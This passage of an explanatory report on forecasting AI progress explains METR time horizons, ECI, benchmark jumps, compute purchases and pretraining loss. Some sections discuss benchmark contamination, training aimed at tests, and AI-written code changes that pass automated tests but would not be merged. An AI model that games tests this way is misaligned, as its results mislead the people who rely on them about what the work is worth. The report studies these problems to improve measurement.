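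In practice nobody knows the slopes either, so Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. On their scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so a gap of 1.5 units is nearly three years of progress. Epoch AI now publishes the index on a scale with larger numbers, where GPT-5 scores 150 instead of about 2.65. Only the gaps between models matter, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged.

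The S-shape is one reason not to read much into a jump on a single benchmark. With a slope of 4, the same improvement of 0.25 units raises one model's score from 50% to 73% but another's only from 88% to 95%.

ECI has its own weaknesses. One number can't describe a model that is good at some things and bad at others. Claude models, for example, do better than the index predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The index also often gives false alarms. When Ho and colleagues tested it on simulated histories, it reliably detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of the histories that contained none. This false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the amount of noise and the period observed.

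Suppose the method catches a real acceleration 95% of the time. With a false-alarm rate of 0.38, the likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.95 / 0.38, or 2.5. A forecaster with a prior of 0.20 should then raise that probability to about 0.38. Even at the lowest false-alarm rate, it should rise only to 0.63. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation.

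### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's measure has units that are easier to picture. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR hires skilled professionals to do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates success to task length:

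P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is the 50% time horizon. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Task length is the time a person would need. AI usually finishes several times faster, so a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean the model works for eight hours.

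METR calculates a confidence interval by randomly resampling tasks and attempts from its data many times and refitting the curve each time. The interval widens when a model solves most of the longest tasks, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, because few failures are left to set the upper limit. When METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks, it raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

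METR is also unsure how long the long tasks are, because it timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) calculated that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The lengths of the tasks that look longest are likely to be overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might cut the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR is very uncertain about the size of the correction. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

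The 50% and 80% horizons can suggest different amounts of progress for the same model. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* pointed out. Those figures imply a shallow curve, with a β of about 0.58. If β had been 1, the same 50% horizon would have meant an 80% horizon of 72 minutes.

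A shallow curve may accurately describe a model that is good at long tasks but unreliable, or it may be an artefact of the fit. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on them flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR demonstrated this by altering the results for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

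When the 50% horizon jumps but the 80% horizon doesn't, forecasters should suspect that the jump comes from the curve fit. Readers of *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay about the faster growth since 2024, noticed this pattern in early 2026. The 80% figures seemed to have returned to an older, slower trend after OpenAI's o3, and one reader took the difference as evidence of noise in the latest 50% figures. A jump in both horizons is only slightly more reassuring. METR (2026) warns in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that the two are not independent estimates, because they come from the same two-parameter curve.

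The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time increases. They found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. OpenAI's models crossed that range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, so progress in those years may have looked faster than it was.

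### Seven explanations for a jump

The earlier worked example used three broad explanations. When interpreting real scores, it helps to divide them further, because each possible cause requires a different check.

| Explanation | What forecasters should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Chance in a small sample | The gain shrinks when the model attempts many new tasks of the same kind |
| Leaked test items, or training aimed at the test | The gain is large on public or familiar tasks and small on private or unfamiliar ones |
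| More computation or better tools during the test | Older models gain too when they have the same budget and tools |
| A changed test version | The scores of old models also change on the new version |
| A laggard catching up | The company's own scores jump, but the best score from any company hardly moves |
| One unusually large training run | Training compute is far above trend, and later models of ordinary size fall back towards the old line |
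| A lasting speed-up | Several later models keep up the faster pace, on different tests and without faster growth in training compute |

Scores can rise by **chance**. METR asked AI models to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful verification showed that their gains were random noise, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 produced improvements of about 1% and 1.5% that held up.

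Repeating a time-horizon test on fresh tasks is much harder, because long tasks are expensive to write and to time. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, objected that the original chart relied on just 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range. Suppose a model would always pass half of all such tasks and always fail the other half. On a random set of 14, it would pass between 4 and 10 about 94% of the time, so a score of 29% or 71% would be unremarkable. Forecasters also focus most on models that set records, and a record score is more likely than an ordinary one to include some good luck.

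**Leaked items and targeted training** are common worries about SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI fixes real problems in open-source software. According to Baker's *Passing tests are not enough* (2026), OpenAI argued in February 2026 that contamination and flaws in test design had made the benchmark a poor measure of frontier progress. Contamination means that the problems or their solutions were in a model's training data.

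Claude Opus 4.6's results show how hard it is to establish a leak. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR removed them, the model's 50% horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while for most models the change was only 5% to 10%. A leak could cause such a drop, but this one is better evidence of a small sample. Almost all of the difference came from a few research-engineering tasks that involve optimising something, and Opus 4.6 was good at optimisation in other tests too. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR concluded that a small number of tasks had probably had a large effect.

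Keeping a benchmark's tasks private does not protect it against training aimed at a whole category of work. Companies now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward for each success. METR notes that any task a program can mark is also a suitable training problem. A company can train on thousands of tasks that resemble the test without seeing any of its items. To detect this, forecasters need a different kind of test from the ones companies practise on.

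**Computation and tools** matter because a model takes most tests inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its steps. METR replaced its scaffold in the January 2026 revision and compared the old and new versions on the same tasks. With the new one, GPT-4o's horizon fell from about 9 minutes to 6, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, suggests that tools such as code interpreters and automatic checkers account for much of the recent improvement attributed to models. If so, older models should improve a good deal when given the same tools. A jump that comes from tools is still a real gain, since customers can use the tools too. But forecasters shouldn't assume that such jumps will continue, because a company may not find equally useful tools every few months.

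The January revision was also **a changed version**. It raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214, although GPT-5 itself hadn't changed, and lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times as long as the original GPT-4's on the old tasks and about 61 times as long on the new ones. METR calculated that horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023 on the old version but every 131 days on the new one.

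Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from slightly different sets of tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that the benchmark has 500 tasks, of which OpenAI used 477 to test GPT-5, Anthropic used 489 to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Epoch AI uses 484. If a model scored 75% on 477 tasks and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be about 72%. That difference could change the order of two closely ranked models but couldn't produce a large jump.

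When **a laggard catches up**, its own scores can jump without any advance at the frontier. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, xAI's Grok 4 has a capability of 2.51, the same as OpenAI's o3. METR added o3 to its chart in April 2025 and Grok 4 in July. Grok 4 may have been a big advance for xAI, but it did not move the frontier. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was at 2.26, about five months behind o3 at the usual pace of progress. If Anthropic had closed that gap with a single release, its own trend would have bent upwards even though AI as a whole was progressing no faster than before.

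**A large training run** can raise capability by a predictable amount. Ho and colleagues estimate that each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 0.39 units of capability when a company keeps the same training recipe. That equals about eight months of ordinary frontier progress. Their estimate comes from three families of Meta's open Llama models, and the separate figures for those families range from six to ten months.

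OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the company's largest model at the time. It scored 0.32 units above GPT-4o, or about seven months' worth of progress. It still scored below o1, an earlier model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, so the larger training run had raised the score less than the change of method had. The suspicion that Mythos Preview also gained from a larger training run was hard to check, because Anthropic had not published the model's training compute.

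In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, which is the best recent candidate for **a lasting speed-up**. As thezvi concedes, the models Anthropic had released by then could also fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old pace. Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, made that explanation much harder to defend because they continued the faster trend.

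The Indian Express reported that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Other things, such as new staff, new data or a research breakthrough, could have started the acceleration, but according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought that none of them could explain why it had lasted so long. Catching up is a poor explanation too, because Claude Opus 4.5 already held the record for time horizon near the start of the period. A measurement fault is harder to rule out, because the 1.9 figure comes from Anthropic's own version of ECI, and a flaw in that index could affect every model on the line.

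Even a speed-up that continues through several models may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* argued that horizons had grown faster since 2024 because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. Once reinforcement learning took up a large share of their computing budget, companies would no longer be able to expand it so quickly, and growth would return to the old rate. By then AI would be about two years ahead of the old trend. The essay expected the slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but the evidence from Anthropic so far suggests that growth is not slowing.

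### Which curve fits the history?

Forecasters can also look for a speed-up in the whole record instead of the latest jump. In the April 2026 study mentioned earlier, Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to each of four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The simplest curve was a straight line. Others included a line with one bend, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. Another was a pair of unconnected straight lines, one for reasoning models such as o1 and one for all other models.

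A flexible curve can nearly always fit old data well, so Epoch AI tested each curve on later results. It fitted the curve to the results up to a certain point, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly to avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index were the three measures that showed acceleration, and the two-line candidate performed best across them. Under this candidate, reasoning models arrived with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. It probably did well because it allows a sudden step as well as a steeper slope, whereas a smooth curve allows no step.

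The study doesn't establish a growth rate, because on any one measure several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, and these curves diverge beyond the existing data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, found the same problem in the time-horizon data, which four different curves fitted about equally well.

Even straight-line extrapolations on METR's logarithmic chart can give quite different dates. METR's revised data give a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025, a forecaster using the slower rate would expect the horizon to reach 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, in August 2027. The faster rate gives December 2026.

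The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. Companies began to use more computation at test time, more reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning within the same few months, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its split between two kinds of model can't separate the effects of these changes. The three measures are not independent. FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, contributes to both ECI and the mathematics index, and all three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training.

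WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line fitting its scores best. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. If AI progress had sped up on all kinds of tasks, WeirdML scores should have risen faster too, so this result favours explanations based on tools or targeted training. It is weak evidence, though, because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a real change of pace hard to detect.

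### What the public record can't separate

Testing the explanations in the table requires data that the public often lacks. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as a forecast of AI milestones and became an audit of the evidence for such forecasts. It covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, of which 35 are open-weight (anyone can download them) and 27 are closed.

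Only seven of the 62 systems have both a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All the open-weight systems have compute estimates, but none has a horizon. Of the 26 closed systems with a horizon, 19 lack a compute estimate, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample. Forecasters therefore can't use this record to tell whether a 2026 jump came from an unusually large training run. Fitting a line to the seven complete cases doesn't help much, because algorithms and data improved while compute grew.

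Costa also measured how METR's change to its test affected the growth rate of horizons. For the seven models with horizons on both versions, Costa plotted the logarithm of the new horizon against the logarithm of the old one. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so a horizon that doubles on the old version grows by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. A slope of 1 would have meant that the new version multiplied every horizon by the same factor and left the growth rate unchanged. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR calculated from much the same data.

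This is a serious problem for any claim to have found a small break in a trend. A change of version could create an apparent speed-up of 20%, or 39% at the top of Costa's interval, even if models kept improving at the same rate. It couldn't make the pace appear to double by itself, so Costa's slope doesn't overturn the 2024 acceleration in ECI or METR's finding about Anthropic. But the slope applies only to METR's two versions, and nobody has made the same comparison for most benchmarks.

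A comparison of only seven models is likely to miss smaller distortions. Costa calculates that it would have an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differed from 1 by about 25%, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models. METR could make future revisions easier to interpret by running a larger and more varied group of old models on each new version.

Costa counted 71 quantitative events, most of them benchmark results, and 52 of the 71 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon work, so many claims of a trend break share a source. A break that also appears in ECI, as the 2024 one does, deserves more weight because most of the underlying tests are different. The 73% figure describes only Costa's sample and probably overstates METR's share of the whole field, since Costa chose systems partly for a planned comparison of compute with capability.

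### Passing a test and doing usable work

A jump may pass all these checks and still exaggerate how useful AI has become. SWE-bench Verified counts a change to a program as a success if it passes automated tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) examined whether maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, would accept such changes. According to The Decoder, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects and would have refused to merge about half of those that had passed the tests.

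METR also had the maintainers review human-written changes, to account for inconsistency in their judgments. According to daily.dev, the maintainers rejected the AI's work for reasons including poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the original problem. The AI systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Unlike human programmers, they had no chance to revise their work after criticism, so METR doesn't present the result as a fundamental limit on what the systems can do.

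The gap clearly affects estimates of capability level, but its effect on estimates of growth is less certain. Suppose test scores rise from 40% to 60%. If maintainers always accept half of the passing changes, usable work rises from 20% to 30%, and both figures grow by half. But if companies train so hard on passing tests that the accepted share falls from 50% to 40%, usable work rises only from 20% to 24%. METR found some evidence that the maintainers' verdicts were improving more slowly than the test scores, but it considers this evidence weaker than its main finding.

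Results vary even more between kinds of work. METR estimates that time horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth was still exponential on some tasks, but that models remained weaker where the work called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

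Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If that holds elsewhere, benchmark jumps overstate the pace of useful progress as well as its level. But METR found the acceleration at Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable detail, and Naam uses little or no data from there.

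## Compute purchases: what chips, data centres and contracts reveal

AI companies can hide their research much more easily than their spending. A data centre needs land and a grid connection, and a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its large contracts. Forecasters therefore often argue from purchases to capability, in roughly these steps:

1. Companies buy the computing power that they expect to use.
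2. They will use it mainly to train stronger models.
3. More training compute makes models more capable.
4. So a large purchase means that much more capable models are coming.

Many people leave the second premise unstated, although it is the weakest of the three. The third has also looked weaker since December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its recent models had needed.

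### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic is the best-documented buyer because it listed its shares in November 2026. A securities filing of 2 November disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At that rate $895 billion would last 50 years, so Anthropic expects to use far more computing power than it does now.

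A forecaster can't tell from the $895 billion total when the chips will arrive. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October stated only that some of the spending would come before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. If 80% of the total fell in the four years from 2027 to 2030, Anthropic would spend about $179 billion a year, compared with about $67 billion a year if 30% did.

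The published totals also rose for reasons that needn't involve new chips. IBTimes UK notes that Reuters reported at least $518 billion on 29 September and that MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion on 26 October. These figures and the $895 billion cover different periods and kinds of commitment, and MarketWatch included spending that Anthropic might never make. The 73% rise from $518 billion to $895 billion in five weeks is therefore not a reliable measure of growth in commitments. Before the filing, the investment site InterCapital could count only about $145 billion in Anthropic's three largest known deals, because the one with Google and Broadcom stated an amount of power but no price.

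### Why companies buy

The first premise is reasonable where the buyer has to pay whatever happens. Reuters reported that about 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. A company that signs such contracts will lose heavily if it doesn't need the chips, so the contracts are better evidence of what its executives believe than their speeches are. Other contracts are much easier to cancel. InterCapital describes a deal between Anthropic and SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, worth up to $45 billion. Either side can end it with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is firmly committed to only about $3.75 billion at any given time.

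Even a firm purchase shows only that executives expect to need the chips, and they may need them to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, and the company said demand had consistently exceeded its supply of compute, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Its funding announcement, on the website of the investor GIC, also describes new capacity as a way to keep pace with customers. Growing demand is some evidence that today's models are useful, but it reveals little about the next ones.

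Scarcity gives companies a reason to buy chips early and to buy more than they expect to use. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needs. If being one chip short costs a company three times as much as having one chip idle, the company should buy enough to have a 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%, chance of covering its needs. An outsider who takes that order as the company's central forecast will overestimate what the company expects to use.

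Competition has a similar effect. When one company signs for a large share of the next two years' chips, its competitors may rush to secure what remains without having learned anything new about their own models. A burst of orders from several companies is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of orders placed independently.

Investors reward large contracts too. After a SpaceX filing confirmed the deal with Anthropic, PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) raised Anthropic's score for "compute independence" from 5 to 8. A company that wants to raise money has a reason to sign such a deal even if its research has not sped up.

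Sometimes the seller provides part of the money. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth roughly $74 billion on paper, while Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. InterCapital notes that Amazon agreed in the same deal to invest up to $25 billion more, as much as a quarter of what Anthropic promised to spend. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix have also invested in Anthropic. A purchase costs the buyer less when the supplier helps pay for it, so it is weaker evidence of the buyer's confidence.

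Circular financing can also make one set of chips look like several. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of about $36 billion being arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. A company created for the purpose would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom would guarantee part of their resale value. A forecaster could then count the same chips three times by adding together a supplier's order book, the new company's debts and Anthropic's lease commitments.

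On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank expected hyperscalers, the companies that build the largest data centres, to issue more than $305 billion of debt during the year. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* reports that their total financial exposure had passed $4 trillion and that some lenders were becoming choosier about data-centre deals.

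The Bank was worried about financial stability, but its warning also matters to forecasters because credit conditions can raise or lower compute purchases without any change in what AI can do. A sudden fall in orders would therefore be as ambiguous as a sudden rise.

Companies have many other reasons to buy compute, so a large order is only weak evidence that a company's research is speeding up. Suppose the order has a probability of 0.9 if research is speeding up and 0.7 if it isn't. A forecaster who began with a probability of 0.20 for a speed-up should raise it only to 0.24.

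### What companies use the chips for

Anthropic's accounts give the second premise some support. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's computing costs in the first half of 2026, compared with at most 44% a year earlier. Training, research and internal use took at least 66%. This is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't now buy chips mainly to serve customers, although it might have served more of them with more chips.

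But "training, research and internal use" includes small experiments, reinforcement learning and the staff's own use of Claude as well as the main training runs, and Anthropic doesn't publish the split.

Chips bought for one purpose can also be used for another. Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool, so it can move chips bought to serve customers to training if demand is lower than expected, or move training chips to serving customers. A company's total capacity therefore sets an upper limit on the size of its training runs, but the actual runs may be far smaller.

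A forecaster looking only at OpenAI's chip purchases would have expected a much larger training run for GPT-5 than the company seems to have carried out. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs (the chips most used for AI) at the start of 2025. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier releases, its training would have needed 10^27 FLOP. Josh You thought a run of that size would take at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more, occupying around half of OpenAI's stock for three months. Josh You called that "pretty irresponsible" because the company also needed the GPUs for customers and experiments. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor.

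### From a contract to one training run

To estimate the compute behind a model, a forecaster has to estimate how many chips a contract covers, then how much of their computing power went into one training run. Even the number of chips is uncertain. PitchBook links the SpaceX contract to more than 220,000 GPUs. At $1.25 billion a month, that is about $7.80 per GPU-hour. But InterCapital describes the contract as also covering a second cluster. If the second cluster doubled the number of GPUs, the price per GPU-hour would halve, and anyone who used $7.80 to estimate the number of chips in other contracts would be off by a factor of two.

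Once the chips are running, the calculation is simple:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time × share used for the run

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. If a company runs 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they can perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A run that gets a tenth of this uses about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

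The table below varies one quantity at a time, using illustrative ranges, and leaves the others at their central values.

| Quantity | Low | Central | High | Resulting training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in service | 70,000 | 100,000 | 140,000 | 2.2 × 10^25 to 4.4 × 10^25 |
| Peak speed (operations per second) | 0.7 × 10^15 | 10^15 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 2.2 × 10^25 to 4.4 × 10^25 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% | 2.3 × 10^25 to 3.9 × 10^25 |
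| Length of the period | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days | 2.1 × 10^25 to 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Share used for one run | 2% | 10% | 50% | 6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^26 |

The share that goes to one run is by far the most uncertain quantity. If the errors are independent, this share accounts for about 86% of the variance in the result on a logarithmic scale. Even if the forecaster narrowed its range to 5–50%, it would still account for about three quarters of the variance.

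Satellite images can show whether a data centre exists, how far construction has got, and how much cooling equipment it has, but not who is using it. SpaceX owns the chips in the Colossus data centre, for example, but Anthropic rents them, so a forecaster who assumed that each data centre's owner uses it would attribute that computing power to the wrong company.

Power contracts limit how many chips a site can run. PitchBook puts the Colossus deal at more than 300 megawatts, or roughly 1,400 watts per GPU, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the maximum of five gigawatts in Anthropic's agreement with Amazon would power about 3.7 million chips. The real number could be quite different, because Amazon is supplying its own chips and may not deliver the full five gigawatts.

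Company filings are the best source for how much a company will pay for computing and whether it can cancel. They may also show roughly how it divides that computing between serving customers and research. But no filing, power contract or photograph shows how a company divides its research chips between one big training run and many small experiments.

This evidence also doesn't show when a training run will start. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January because he wanted stronger safeguards first. Smaller-scale research continued, so the chips were not simply idle.

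### Smaller training runs than outsiders thought

A few days later, on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. He did so in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to a proposal from OpenAI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that many of the models had used far less. It also reports that Sam McCandlish made the same disclosure that day and added that outsiders generally overestimated the compute behind Claude models. Some of the models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier.

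The figure looks surprisingly small next to Anthropic's spending. The company spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that would rent about two billion chip-hours, enough for about 2.8 × 10^27 operations at the speed and utilisation used above. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use only 3.5% of that, or about 9% if chips were rented at $7.80 an hour. Unless these prices are far too low, most of Anthropic's research compute goes to something other than the main training run of any one released model.

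Before this disclosure, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had guessed from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that Claude Mythos Preview took around 10^27 FLOP. That is at least ten times what most of the year's Claude models used. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the guess.

Kaplan said "most", so Mythos Preview may be an exception, and the guess was not necessarily ten times too high. Mythos Preview was larger than Anthropic's earlier models, so it is more likely than a typical Claude model to have passed 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a forecaster gave this a probability of 0.70 before Kaplan's statement. The statement is nearly as probable if Mythos Preview passed 10^26 FLOP (say 0.8) as if it did not (0.9), so the forecaster's probability falls only to about 0.67.

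McCandlish's remark about overestimates casts more doubt on Greenblatt's exact figure, because it suggests that outsiders' methods are biased upward. Greenblatt's figure was roughly on the industry's long-run trend, so a much lower true figure would put Mythos Preview below that trend in compute, even though it was well above trend in capability. The training run could still have been large by Anthropic's standards.

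The disclosures also weaken the third premise of the argument from purchases. A bigger run does produce a better model if the training recipe stays the same, but McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. That fits METR's view, as The Indian Express reported it, that the acceleration at Anthropic didn't come from faster growth in training compute.

The effects of algorithms and compute are hard to separate, though. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an example with made-up numbers, one method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A company with few chips might test the method, find almost no benefit and abandon it. A company with many chips would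 get the fourfold gain, and an outsider might attribute all of it to better research.

The argument from purchases is therefore stronger if it is about research. More chips allow more and larger experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and these improve models even if the final training runs stay below 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish still regards compute as an important foundation for AI research, and expects that progress could speed up without much larger runs as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms. In this version, a large purchase is evidence about the pace of progress a year or two later, after the chips have arrived and researchers have had time to use them, but it isn't evidence of how good the experiments will be. Todd suggests watching compute prices for signs that algorithms are improving quickly, though customer demand would also raise prices.

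### Pretraining loss as a more direct measure

Since neither purchases nor the size of a run tracks capability closely, OpenAI has proposed a measure that lies between compute and capability. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Researchers then test it on held-out text, which it hasn't seen. If the test text has N tokens and the model gives the i-th correct token a probability of p_i, the pretraining loss is

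L = −(1/N) × (log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_N)

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss calculated with natural logarithms. Lower is better for both. A loss of 0.99 means a perplexity of about 2.7, so the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.76 means a perplexity of about 2.1.

More compute, better algorithms and better data all lower the loss, so the loss captures their combined effect even when the size of the training run is unknown. Its main drawback for outsiders is that they can't calculate it themselves and companies rarely publish it.

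In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures and argued that AI companies should use the measure to set common limits on development. His post lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and 0.91 for GPT-4, which could make good use of written reasoning. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining research is conceivable as early as 2027.

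Loss stays useful for longer than benchmarks, which strong models soon saturate. OpenAI has tracked the same kind of measure since its early models, through several generations of tests. The steep fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 is also a reason not to dismiss compute purchases altogether, since Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in small part to automation.

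The history is less useful for predicting particular abilities. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. thezvi doubts that the fall in loss necessarily caused the gains in mathematics, because almost everything about AI models improved over the same years. A forecaster can reasonably take a large drop in loss as a sign that new abilities are coming, without knowing which ones.

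Equal drops in loss don't represent equal progress either. Text is never fully predictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor is 0.60, the drop from 0.99 to 0.91 removed about 21% of the loss above the floor, while a smaller drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove about 38%. Progress could therefore be speeding up even when the curve seems to flatten.

Comparing companies is harder still, because they use different test texts and different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer divides a passage into 250 tokens and a model's loss is 0.90 per token, or 225 in total. If another tokenizer divides the same passage into 230 longer tokens, a model that predicts the passage equally well has the same total loss, but its loss per token is 0.98. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text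 with OpenAI's tokenizer. The model's loss was 0.819, which Microsoft considered close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For other companies, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested measuring loss per byte of text.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

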